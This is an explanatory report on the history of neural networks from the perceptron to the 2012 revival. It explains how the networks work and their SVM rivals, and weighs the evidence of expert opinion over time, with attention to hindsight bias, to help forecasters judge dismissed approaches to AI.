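# What signals came before the revival of neural networks, and how forecasters should weigh dismissed approaches to AI

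## What neural networks are, and how they fell from favour and returned

A neural network is a computer program made of simple connected units. It learns from examples how strong each connection should be, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence uses neural networks, but most researchers gave up on them by about 1970, returned to them in the mid-1980s and gave up again in the late 1990s. Then, between about 2009 and 2012, neural networks overtook the other methods for recognising speech and images.

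Neural networks were once a dismissed approach, meaning a line of research that most experts in the field consider unlikely to produce important results, but they later displaced the methods the experts preferred. Some approaches that experts dismiss today may do the same, though presumably most will not, so forecasters have a practical reason to study this case. Whether a careful observer could have recognised neural networks as an exception in advance depends on how the networks work, what rival methods offered and what researchers had published by then.

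### Units, weights and layers

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who kept working on neural networks when few others did, describes the most common kind as three layers of units. The input units hold the raw information, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture. They connect to a layer of "hidden" units, and these connect to the output units, which give the answer. Every connection has a weight, a number (possibly negative) that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by its weight and adds up the results. In the simplest design, it sends a 1 if the total is above a threshold and a 0 otherwise. Researchers call a network with several hidden layers "deep", which is where the term "deep learning" comes from.

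*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes a network small enough to work through by hand. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Inputs A and B each connect to the network's only hidden unit and to the output unit, and these four connections each have a weight of +1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

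| A | B | Total at hidden unit | Hidden unit sends | Total at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit comes on only when both inputs are on, and its weight of −2 then cancels the two signals that would otherwise switch on the output. The task is impossible without a hidden unit. Suppose A and B connect only to the output unit, with weights *v* and *w* and a threshold *t*. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must come on for either input alone, so *v* and *w* are each greater than *t*. Then *v* + *w* is also greater than *t*, and the unit wrongly comes on when both inputs are 1.

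### How a network learns

In that example a person picked the weights. Nobody can do that for a network with millions of weights, so the program has to find them by training. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the usual procedure in a review of the field for *Nature*. The program takes a few labelled examples, such as pictures marked "house" or "dog", computes its answers and measures their error. For each weight, it calculates how much the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process with more examples until the error stops falling. The researchers then test the network on examples it was not trained on, because it may have done little more than memorise the training examples.

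Hidden units make this difficult. Each example comes with a correct answer for the output units, but nobody has a correct answer for a hidden unit. Backpropagation gets round the problem by starting at the output and working backwards. Write *o* for what a unit sends out, *t* for what an output unit should have sent, and *f′* for the slope of a unit's response, that is, how much its output changes when its total input changes slightly. Rumelhart and colleagues assign each unit an error signal, δ:

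- For an output unit, δ = (*t* − *o*) × *f′*.
- For a hidden unit, take every unit that it feeds, multiply that unit's δ by the weight of the connection between them, add up the results, and multiply the sum by *f′*.

The weight from one unit to another then changes by a small constant times the sending unit's *o* times the receiving unit's δ. A hidden unit's share of the error therefore depends on how strongly it feeds the units with errors, and a single backward pass covers every layer. This is the chain rule of school calculus, applied repeatedly. The method needs units with a smooth response. It does not work with the on-or-off units in the example above, because their slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite.

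The procedure is not guaranteed to find good weights. The error is like the height of a landscape, and the weights are like a position on it. For a network of simple linear units with no hidden layer, the landscape is a bowl with one lowest point. Hidden units can add other low points, called local minima, and training might stop at one where the error is still high. Rumelhart and colleagues reported in 1985 that this was not a serious problem in the tasks they tried, but many researchers kept worrying about it for the next twenty years.

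Another idea, convolution, matters a great deal for images. In a convolutional network, each unit in a layer takes input from only a small patch of the picture, and all the units that detect the same feature share the same weights. An edge looks much the same wherever it appears, so the network does not need to learn to detect it separately in each part of the picture. A unit that covers an entire 28-by-28-pixel picture needs 784 weights, while a detector that slides a five-by-five patch across it needs only 25. Later "pooling" layers merge the signals of neighbouring units, so that a small shift in an object's position hardly changes the result.

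### The two rivals

Connectionism is the research programme that seeks intelligence in networks of simple learned units. In its older rival, symbolic AI, people write explicit rules and symbols for the machine to reason with. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of symbolic AI's leaders, started from the belief that a program with enough structured facts and premises would eventually become broadly intelligent. In the 1980s this approach produced "expert systems", which encoded the knowledge of specialists in fields such as medicine or law. The most ambitious project was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense. By 2017 his team had entered 24.5 million rules. The approach was appealing because a person can read a rule and correct it, whereas the knowledge in a neural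 network is spread across its weights.

The support vector machine (SVM) came later and competed more directly, since it too learns from examples. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995), written at AT&T Bell Labs, set out the method. It treats each example as a point in space and finds the flat boundary that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Only the points nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position. If no flat boundary can separate the classes, the method adds coordinates computed from the original ones. For exclusive or, adding a third coordinate, A × B, to each pair of inputs allows the rule "A + B − 2AB is greater than 0.5" to sort all four cases correctly. The little network computed the same sum, with its hidden unit in place of the product. However, an SVM's user chooses the kind of extra coordinate beforehand, while a neural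 network has to learn its hidden units.

In return, the SVM offered guarantees that neural networks lacked. Training an SVM has a single best answer, which standard methods find efficiently. A shortcut called the kernel lets the program compare examples in the larger space without computing the extra coordinates. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Cortes and Vapnik worked in a space of about 10^16 dimensions, and each classifier needed on average only 190 support vectors. They could also prove that, when a boundary separates the training examples without mistakes, the expected error on new examples is no higher than the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. That theorem made it reasonable for a researcher in the late 1990s to prefer SVMs to neural networks.

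### From the perceptron to 2012

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, presented the perceptron, an early neural network that he later built as a machine with 400 light sensors and about 1,000 units. It caught on quickly, and *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes an estimate by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two critics at MIT, that perhaps a hundred groups took it up. But nobody could train all the layers. Liu (2024), in the lecture slides *Neural networks, 1900*, recounts that Rosenblatt's group and two others tried and failed, and Rosenblatt settled for training only the last set of weights. Minsky and Papert published a book criticising the perceptron in 1969, and by about 1970 funding and researchers had moved to symbolic AI. Liu rejects as a myth the account, often taught to students, that the perceptron fell from favour only because it could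 not compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Researchers already knew that a network with hidden units could compute it.

Neural networks returned to favour in the mid-1980s. Several people had worked out backpropagation independently, including Paul Werbos in his 1974 Harvard thesis. Few noticed until *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) appeared in *Nature*. Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton, applied backpropagation to convolutional networks at Bell Labs. By the late 1990s his system was reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States.

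Despite that success, attempts to use neural networks on larger and more complicated images went badly, and most machine-learning researchers had moved to other methods by the end of the 1990s, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. *Deep Nets* (2018) associates the decline with the rise of support vector machines (SVMs) and related methods. Symbolic AI was not an attractive alternative either, because the market for expert systems had collapsed in the late 1980s.

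Interest began to return around 2006, when a small group with Canadian funding found a way to train deep networks one layer at a time before the final round of backpropagation. In this report, "the revival" means the narrower period from about 2009 to 2012, when neural networks overtook other methods. In speech recognition, this began in 2009, when a neural network set a record on a standard test, helped by graphics chips that made training 10 or 20 times faster. By 2012, Android phones were using versions of the same network. In image recognition, a network from Hinton's group won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, by a wide margin.

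People usually date the revival to 2012 because the field changed methods after that year's ImageNet contest. SVMs had won in 2010 and 2011, but almost every entrant in 2013 used a neural network. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a rival group in Switzerland, objects to the date. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, points to three handwriting competitions that his group's network won in 2009, and *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* cites a 2011 contest in recognising traffic signs, where a convolutional network made half as many errors as people did. His objection is fair and useful for forecasting, because networks were winning public contests before most of the field changed its mind in 2012, and a forecaster could have noticed.

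### Five cut-off dates and the evidence each allows

To find out, we can imagine an observer who stops reading on a fixed date and then estimates how likely neural networks are to overtake their rivals. We use five cut-off dates, each the last day of a year, and neural networks were faring differently at each.

| Cut-off date | How neural networks stood |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Backpropagation is newly famous. Minsky and Papert have just reissued their book with fresh criticism. |
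| 1998 | Networks read cheques, but researchers are leaving for SVMs. |
| 2003 | The approach is out of favour, and the layer-by-layer method is three years off. |
| 2009 | A network holds a speech record. ImageNet is new and little noticed. |
| 2011 | SVMs have won ImageNet twice. A network has won the traffic-sign contest. |

The observer may use only what someone had published by the date. Figures that a historian compiled later are acceptable if the raw numbers were already public, as with computer prices, because a diligent person could have compiled them then. Hindsight may still influence which figures the historian chooses to compile. Failures count as much as successes, because any winner looks inevitable if the evidence against it is left out. The record for 1998 should therefore include the cheque reader, the disappointing attempts on bigger images and the good results of the SVM.

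These rules guard against hindsight bias, which Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define as the belief that an event is more predictable after it happens than it was before. In their example, a doctor who is shown a recent X-ray with an obvious tumour insists that a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier one. They distinguish three levels: misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), thinking the outcome was inevitable ("it had to happen"), and thinking that one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Thinking seriously about other explanations seems to help. Here, that means asking, at each date, what people would now say about the same evidence if SVMs had kept winning.

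The strength of hindsight bias is still somewhat unsettled. The classic 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), found that telling people how a historical episode ended made them rate that ending as more likely, even when the reported ending was false. FORRT's database of repeated studies lists three attempts to replicate this work under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. One succeeded and two failed. The evidence that people misremember their earlier judgements looks stronger than the evidence for other forms of the bias. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people's memories of what they had expected shifted towards what then happened, although their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it was went down. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* likewise found that people's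 memory of their confidence before a task shifted towards how well they had actually done.

Hindsight bias matters here mainly through its effect on memory, because much of the history of neural networks comes from people who took part in it and told the story afterwards. LeCun and colleagues, all three of them leaders of the comeback, wrote in 2015 that the field had "largely forsaken" neural networks. Schmidhuber has revised his account as recently as 2026, and much of it argues that his own laboratory made the advances first. They may all have their facts right, but they have had years to fit their memories to the outcome, and they have credit at stake. Roese and Vohs also report that the better the story, the stronger the bias. Later recollections can therefore help to find or explain documents, but they cannot replace them. Documents have faults too, since scientists write to win grants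 and arguments, but nobody writing in 1995 knew about the success neural networks would have in 2012. In 1995 Cortes and Vapnik recommended their new learning machine as being "as powerful and universal as neural networks", a comparison that would have done little to recommend it if everyone already thought neural networks worthless.

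## What experts said about neural networks from the 1960s to the 1980s

Nobody seems to have polled AI researchers about neural networks in the 1960s or 1970s, so we have to infer their views from other evidence, such as who paid for the research, which papers conferences accepted and what people remembered later. Some of this evidence is much better than the rest.

### How to establish what experts once thought

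Good evidence of a past consensus has a date, reflects the views of many experts, and comes from people who did not yet know how things would turn out. The list below ranks the usual kinds of evidence by that standard, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | How many experts held a view, and how far they disagreed | Anything the pollster did not ask |
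| Conference acceptance | What reviewers treated as part of their subject | Why they turned a topic away |
| Funding decisions | What officials and their advisers would pay for | The view of most researchers, since a few officials decide and may have other aims |
| Textbooks and collections | What leading researchers wanted students to learn | Opinion at the moment of printing, since books lag behind |
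| Review reports | One person's judgement, with reasons | Whether anybody agreed |
| Recollections | Motives and doubts that nobody wrote down | What people believed before they knew the outcome |

The ranking is only a rule of thumb. An agency may turn down a proposal because it doubts the science or because it has run out of money. An editor may leave a topic out of a textbook because it seems worthless or because another department teaches it.

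The answer also depends on who counts as an expert. Brain scientists, electrical engineers and AI researchers had different opinions about neural networks in the 1960s. The most relevant experts here are those who were trying to make machines intelligent, by whatever method, because a forecaster would have asked them.

### The departures before the 1969 book

The familiar story is that one book ended neural network research. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes a typical version from 1988, in which Frank Rosenblatt made inflated claims for the perceptron, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out its limitations in *Perceptrons*, and research money then moved almost entirely to symbolic AI. Minsky helped to spread this story, telling the *New Yorker* in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, "but our book put a stop to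 those". The reported size of the field seems to have grown over time. The 1969 book mentions hundreds of projects and experiments, but when Olazaran interviewed Minsky some twenty years later, Minsky recalled "maybe thousands of projects".

Mikel Olazaran, a doctoral student in Edinburgh, travelled to the United States in the autumn of 1989 to interview people who had worked on neural networks. Most of them had left the field years before *Perceptrons* came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had a reliable rule for training one layer of weights and looked for a rule that would train two. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". The group then turned to adaptive antennas and filters, where the one-layer rule worked very well. Widrow dated the change to about 1965 or 1966, when he said a colleague, Marcian Hoff, left to join Intel. Hoff cannot have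 joined Intel then, because the company did not exist until 1968. But Widrow's group published a paper on adaptive antennas in 1967, so the new work had begun before *Perceptrons* appeared.

The second group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had built a neural network machine called Minos. Charles Rosen, one of the group's leaders, remembered that by the mid-1960s money was running out and "it was getting harder to do a little more each time". The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and later built a robot called Shakey. Peter Hart, who joined in 1966, found neural networks already out of fashion there. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates SRI's artificial intelligence centre to 1966, which supports these memories.

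Only the third group, Rosenblatt's at Cornell, was still working on perceptrons when the book came out. Rosenblatt was planning a machine called Tobermory that would see, hear and speak, but he died in a boating accident in 1971.

Minsky's arguments still had an effect, because people had heard them long before 1969. Minsky and Rosenblatt quarrelled at conferences from the late 1950s, and Minsky published objections in 1961. Rosen complained that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". It seems that the criticism helped to drive people out, and that most of them had left before the book came out.

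Olazaran's theory deserves more caution than his dates. He belongs to a school of sociology which holds that technical superiority is the result of winning a scientific controversy and so cannot explain who wins. On that view, Rosenblatt lost because he lacked allies. But Widrow and the SRI researchers gave a plainer reason in their interviews, which was that they could not train more than one layer and had run out of ideas. Liu's history also describes three groups that failed at the same task. The technical failure was real, though a lack of allies probably made it harder to survive.

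### How far the specialists disagreed

Rosenblatt's public optimism was extravagant. After a press event in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which was paying for the work, expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron only had to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view, and it got 97 out of 100 right. But Rosenblatt's 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers efficiently. Symbolic AI was oversold too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though Minsky denied the quotation. Both sides oversold their work, so overselling alone can hardly explain why only one of them lost its support.

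Leaders of symbolic AI published their low opinion of neural networks early. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural network papers out of *Computers and Thought*, their influential 1963 collection, and explained that progress in that approach was "barely discernible". In 1969 Minsky and Papert doubted that networks with more layers than the ones their theorems covered would do any better. However, they called this an "intuitive judgement" and said that finding out whether it was correct was an important research problem.

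Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that the book mistook a first step for the finished design, and that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". Widrow thought the book's results were irrelevant to the more complicated machines his group had studied. Nils Nilsson, then at SRI, later recalled believing that neural networks "would have some use at some future time". Neither Widrow nor Nilsson went back to them in the 1970s. Researchers can leave a field because it is stuck without believing it will stay stuck, and a forecaster who counted only the departures would have missed this.

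Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that the official history, in which the 1969 book proved that the whole neural network approach had to be abandoned, developed because it helped to establish symbolic AI as the legitimate way to do AI. He found that specialists had considerable room to interpret the same results differently.

### The contest for money

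The Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, made small grants. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, told Olazaran that it had about $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA supplied about 75% of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, according to an estimate that Olazaran cites. It concentrated the money on a few centres devoted to symbolic AI. According to the National Research Council, roughly a third of the $2.3 million a year that went to Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, paid for AI research. That is about $770,000 a year, or 15 to 19 times the amount Denicoff mentioned.

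The same people at SRI sought funding before and after they changed their method, which makes their case close to a natural experiment. They had run short of funds while working on neural networks, and then won ARPA's support for six or seven years as a robotics group using symbolic methods. Rosen said it took a year and a half to two years to persuade the agency, partly because some of the people they had to convince "didn't like perceptrons". But the group had also switched from proposing a machine that classified patterns to proposing a mobile robot, and the Defense Department could imagine uses for a robot.

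Minsky and Papert knew that money was at stake. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admits to "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and says that part of the motive was to stop funds and effort going into misleading applications of neural networks. Minsky told Olazaran that the perceptron researchers had been trying to get money for bigger machines. Minsky and Papert were therefore competing with the people they criticised. That doesn't make the mathematics in *Perceptrons* wrong, but a reader in 1969 would have had reason to give less weight to the parts that rested on their intuition.

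How Rosenblatt's own research funding ran out is less clear. Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums "well before" *Perceptrons*, mainly because the work promised no large practical benefit. But Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's biology division, said at a memorial event in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until quite recently. O'Brien blamed the loss on the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that confined military research money to military needs. He may have been counting grants for other work, since Rosenblatt also ran memory experiments on rats and had a project in astronomy. If O'Brien was right about the cause, Rosenblatt lost some of the money to a rule that applied to every science the Pentagon funded, so the loss is poor evidence of what anyone thought of neural networks.

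### Thin evidence from the 1970s

The best-known review of AI from this decade is a dated opinion from an able outsider, so it is weak evidence of what insiders thought. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his assessment and comments by four scientists, among them Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his survey as a lay person's impression after two months of reading and discussion with people in the field.

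The failures Lighthill described were also mostly in work other than neural networks. The encyclopaedia article *Lighthill report* explains that some programs had succeeded, but only in narrow areas, because they needed more detailed knowledge than anyone could enter by hand. This disappointed researchers who had hoped for general methods. Lighthill was more favourable towards computer studies of the brain, where neural networks had successfully modelled biological data. He was praising networks as a tool for brain science, which left open whether they could recognise speech or read handwriting. If anything, a forecaster who relied on his review would have lowered their expectations of symbolic AI.

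Michie also polled AI researchers in the early 1970s, but the poll is best known for its question about when machines would reach human-level intelligence. It is unclear from the answers which method the respondents expected to achieve this.

Leaving neural networks out of the discussion was arguably a stronger sign of dismissal than attacking them would have been. Olazaran cites a historian's finding that the organisers of a major AI conference in 1973 decided not to accept papers on pattern recognition, the subject closest to neural networks. In a 1976 paper on the foundations of symbolic AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon counted in favour of the symbolic approach "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligence might work. They did not try to refute neural networks there, and wrote as if there were nothing to refute.

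Research on neural networks continued, mostly outside the main AI centres. Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg, Stephen Grossberg and others studied networks that store memories or learn without a teacher. Grossberg, who was a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, later complained of Minsky and Papert's "intellectual indifference and political hostility". Anyone who also read about the brain in those years would have known of this research, but a person who read only AI publications could easily have believed that it had ended.

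### A divided reception in the 1980s

The field grew quickly after backpropagation became famous in 1986. Olazaran reports that 60 people attended a neural network meeting in Santa Barbara in 1985, and 160 attended one in Snowbird, Utah, in 1986, where the organisers had to turn applicants away. The first large conference, in San Diego in 1987, drew 1,500 people, and its successor in 1988 drew 2,200. Pennisi reported at the time, in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, that courses were turning students away for lack of places and that industry was investing millions of dollars. At the 1986 meeting, nobody recognised Widrow until he introduced himself. He remembered that it felt like a family reunion, that some papers made sense and some did not, and that "no-one was being terribly critical".

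These crowds are weaker evidence of a change of mind than they look. Two researchers at MIT's business school surveyed 700 neural network researchers in 1990 and found that three-quarters had entered the field since 1984. About 34% came from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences and 18% from computer science. Much of the growth therefore came from people who had never worked in AI and had no earlier opinion to give up. A conference could grow from 60 to 2,200 people in three years while most of the original sceptics stayed sceptical.

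Experts disagreed about the revival of neural networks. Tomaso Poggio, who worked on machine vision at MIT, joked that a virus infected brain scientists every twenty years and made them uncritically enthusiastic about a new idea. He saw interesting problems behind the "irritating hype" but no solution to vision or speech, and he thought there was "a good possibility they will go the way of perceptrons". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended the symbolic approach, argued in 1988 that networks might explain how a brain manipulates symbols but added nothing to the theory of thought. They thought that question had been settled for about thirty years. The psychologist George Miller, by contrast, called the new work the most important revolution in psychology in his lifetime. Others, such as the philosopher Andy Clark, expected that a full account of the mind would need both approaches.

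DARPA's response was mixed too. Jasper Lupo, a manager at the agency, told the 1988 conference that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb". A study for DARPA had proposed spending $390 million over eight years, or about $49 million a year. The agency approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year, partly to compare neural networks with rival methods. Its deputy director of research admitted that this was a gamble, because nobody could yet show in theory that large networks would do well on large problems.

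Minsky and Papert centred their criticism on that same uncertainty. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, they described backpropagation as another form of hill-climbing, the old technique of improving a solution by small steps. They said hill-climbing worked on easy problems but usually became impractical on large ones. They pointed to a network that Rumelhart and colleagues had trained to tell whether an odd number of its four inputs were on. Training took 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 possible patterns, or 45,200 in all. Rumelhart and colleagues counted this as a success, but Minsky and Papert replied that nobody could tell whether the result was good or bad without knowing why training took so long.

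Papert made the case to a wider audience by retelling the story of Snow White. In it, symbolic AI is the jealous sister who wants all of DARPA's money, and she sends Minsky and Papert as huntsmen to kill neural networks. They bring back the heart of a pig instead, because their proofs applied only to a simple class of network and the field wrongly took them as proof against every kind. Papert was still skeptical of the revival. He argued that the new theories might be "built on quicksand", since they rested on toy-sized problems, and that networks "scale very badly". He thought the famous demonstrations could easily have run on the computers of 1970, and attributed the excitement to changes in intellectual fashion. Minsky conceded slightly more in the interview with Olazaran. He said that an efficient method in the 1960s meant one that learned in a few thousand trials, and that with faster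 computers a million was "not so bad". But he still saw no proof that the new networks solved any difficult problem.

Experts on both sides were also poor at predicting one another. Papert recalls that at the end of 1985 he knew research on neural networks was increasing, but would not have believed it was about to become the main topic of conversation in AI. In 1991, after studying the dispute for several years, Olazaran thought it was clear that this time it would not end with the rejection of either side. By the end of the 1990s, most machine-learning researchers had given up neural networks again.

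### The consensus at the end of 1969 and of 1988

At the end of 1969, most researchers trying to build intelligent machines in the United States considered neural networks a poor use of their time. This is close to certain for the leaders of symbolic AI, who said so in print, and for ARPA, which funded other work. It is likely for the rest, because two of the three main neural network groups had left the subject, and the evidence for when they left does not depend on memory alone. It is much less certain that most of these researchers thought neural networks would never work. Nobody polled them, and some of those who had left apparently thought the approach might work. The same was probably true through the 1970s, although the evidence for that decade is largely what researchers left out of their papers and conferences.

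At the end of 1988, the first of the five cut-off dates, experts had no real consensus on neural networks. Thousands of people were working on them, several of the most respected figures in AI expected them to fail on problems of realistic size, and DARPA had agreed to provide less than a third of the annual funding its advisers wanted. These facts come from documents written at the time by people on both sides, so they are about as reliable as this kind of history gets. A forecaster at that date would have had to judge a contested approach and decide whether Minsky and Papert were right about how neural networks would perform on larger problems.

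## What experts said from 1990 to 2012

Neural networks were "extremely popular" in the early 1990s, according to *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), which Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote at Microsoft well before the revival. They said researchers had lost interest over the previous five years, or since about 1998. Doubts had already appeared in print in 1994, and two researchers at Bell Labs had even bet on the outcome.

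### The statisticians' doubts in 1994

In 1994 the journal *Statistical Science* published a long review of neural networks for statisticians, with comments from other researchers. Bienenstock and Geman pointed out in *Comment* that after about ten years of intense activity, "the number of concrete industrial applications is still rather limited". They wrote that many supposed applications were really demonstrations, and that programs built for a single job often outperformed the networks. Their example of such a demonstration was NETtalk, a well-known network that learned to turn written English into speech.

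Networks did read handwritten digits well, but Bienenstock and Geman considered digits a special case. There are only ten of them, they consist of thin lines, and researchers had very large sets of examples with each digit already separated from its neighbours. Even on digits, a much simpler method typically did nearly as well, and often better. It stores all the training examples and gives each new digit the label of the one it most resembles.

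Bienenstock and Geman expected objects in ordinary scenes to be harder. To recognise a chair, a program needs a description that stays nearly the same when the lighting, position or viewing angle changes. They thought that learning such descriptions from examples was "nearly impossible with realistic training sets", so people would have to design them. This criticism is more useful than a general complaint about hype because we can infer from it what would prove it wrong. The argument would no longer apply if somebody collected a far larger training set than anyone in 1994 thought realistic.

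The two authors had some professional reason to be unenthusiastic about neural networks. They noted that neural networks were attracting top science students while many statistics departments complained that they could not find first-rate students. Still, they thought the popularity of neural networks had been good for science because it brought people from many disciplines to work on interesting problems.

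Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, was warmer toward the field in a comment printed directly after Bienenstock and Geman's. Talk of imitating the brain had put him off at first, but he changed his mind after five years of attending the field's meetings and refereeing its papers. He found that most of the researchers worked on hard prediction problems and used whatever method gave the lowest error, with no real loyalty to neural networks. They asked one another "what's your accuracy?" where a statistician would ask about the model behind the data. If he was right, much of the field would leave neural networks as soon as another method scored better and return just as readily, and both later happened.

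### The bets between Jackel and Vapnik

Larry Jackel headed the adaptive systems research group at Bell Labs. In 1995 he made two bets with Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of SVMs.

Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with stated conditions and error bounds, explaining why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, on the condition that he would also win if he worked out the theory himself. In the second bet, Vapnik predicted that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

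Both men lost their bets, because no such theory had arrived by 2000 and people were still using the networks in 2005. Vapnik would have done much better if he had bet on what researchers would publish instead of what people would use, since by 2000 papers on neural networks had become hard to get accepted at the leading conferences.

These bets are unusually good evidence because they have a date, a deadline and a clear way to lose. But they show the views of only two people, one of whom had a rival method to promote. Jackel's side is perhaps more revealing, because he managed a group that had built successful networks and still accepted that nobody in 1995 could explain why they worked. His optimistic bet was that a theory would appear within five years. Neither man bet that networks would take over speech and image recognition.

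Vapnik, too, thought neural networks had some use. He co-signed *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, an undated abstract from AT&T's laboratories by LeCun, Bengio and colleagues. The abstract named both neural networks and SVMs as methods that had succeeded on problems with hundreds of thousands of examples.

### What conference reviewers objected to

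Neural network researchers founded the NIPS conference, short for Neural Information Processing Systems, in the late 1980s. A founder's account on a Caltech website describes inviting the first two speakers to cover the engineering and biological sides of neural networks, and Jackel was among the organisers. But by 2000, Simard and colleagues recorded, the organisers were pointing out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. Submissions with titles that mentioned SVMs did better than average, as did those that mentioned Bayesian networks or variational methods, which are techniques for reasoning with probabilities.

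Simard and colleagues gave no figures, and a correlation does not show the reviewers' reasons. The strongest researchers might already have moved to other methods, leaving weaker papers under the old name. Authors with good results might also have kept the unfashionable words out of their titles. But these things happen when a subject is in decline, so the remark is good evidence of that whichever explanation is right.

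The evidence for the following years comes mostly from later recollections. In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton recalled that NIPS once rejected a paper of his. A friend on the programme committee explained that the conference had already accepted one paper on deep learning and could hardly accept two. Hinton also said that Yoshua Bengio, who led a neural network group in Montreal, submitted a paper to a major machine learning conference in about 2009, and one reviewer replied that neural network papers had no place there.

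The best-known case is from 2012, when Yann LeCun wrote to the organisers of CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, to withdraw a paper after hostile reviews. The paper was very probably *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), which LeCun co-wrote and which dates from that February. It presents a program that labels every pixel in an image with a category, such as road or sky. The program set records on three standard datasets, with 8, 33 and 170 categories. It processed a small image in less than a second and was about ten times faster than its competitors.

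According to Hinton, one reviewer objected that the paper gave them no insight into computer vision, because everything in it was learned. In *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning*, a talk at a CVPR workshop a year later, LeCun (2013) described the practice behind such an objection. Since the late 1950s, people had designed features by hand, such as particular kinds of edge, and the program had learned only how to combine them. Designing features was a large part of a vision researcher's skill. A network that found its own features could get the best scores without teaching the reader anything new about how vision works.

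On that view, the reviewer was judging what counts as a contribution to the subject, and could have agreed that the network was the most accurate method available. The reviews are therefore good evidence that networks were unwelcome at CVPR, but weak evidence that anyone there had considered how far networks might improve. The objection was also not quite true of this paper, because Farabet and colleagues used an older, hand-designed method to merge neighbouring pixels into regions, and two of their three listed contributions were about choosing among those regions.

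Hinton also misremembered a small detail when he said that the conference rejected the paper, because LeCun had withdrawn it. The reviewers wrote within a few months of the end of 2011, the last of the five cut-off dates, and well before the ImageNet result in October 2012. Three years later LeCun gave a keynote talk at the same conference.

### How far the dismissal spread

Many people who dismissed neural networks had never tried them. Pascal Fua, a vision researcher, told CVPR Daily (2020) that when he was a new doctoral student he heard that neural networks did not work and that he should not touch them. He followed the advice, so he knew very little about them until 2012. He did not say when he received it. If a hundred students avoid a subject because their supervisors told them to, they will later look like a hundred sceptical experts to anyone counting opinions, although only the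 supervisors formed a judgement.

Teaching had the same effect. Understanding AI's history includes a former student's account of the artificial intelligence course at Princeton in autumn 2008, where the lecture and the textbook gave the student the impression that neural networks had become a backwater. Fei-Fei Li, who was building ImageNet in the same building at the time, wrote in a memoir that most people in her field saw the neural network as a "dusty artifact". Li was hardly thinking about neural networks then, so she had less reason than Hinton or LeCun to exaggerate how dismissive others had been of the approach.

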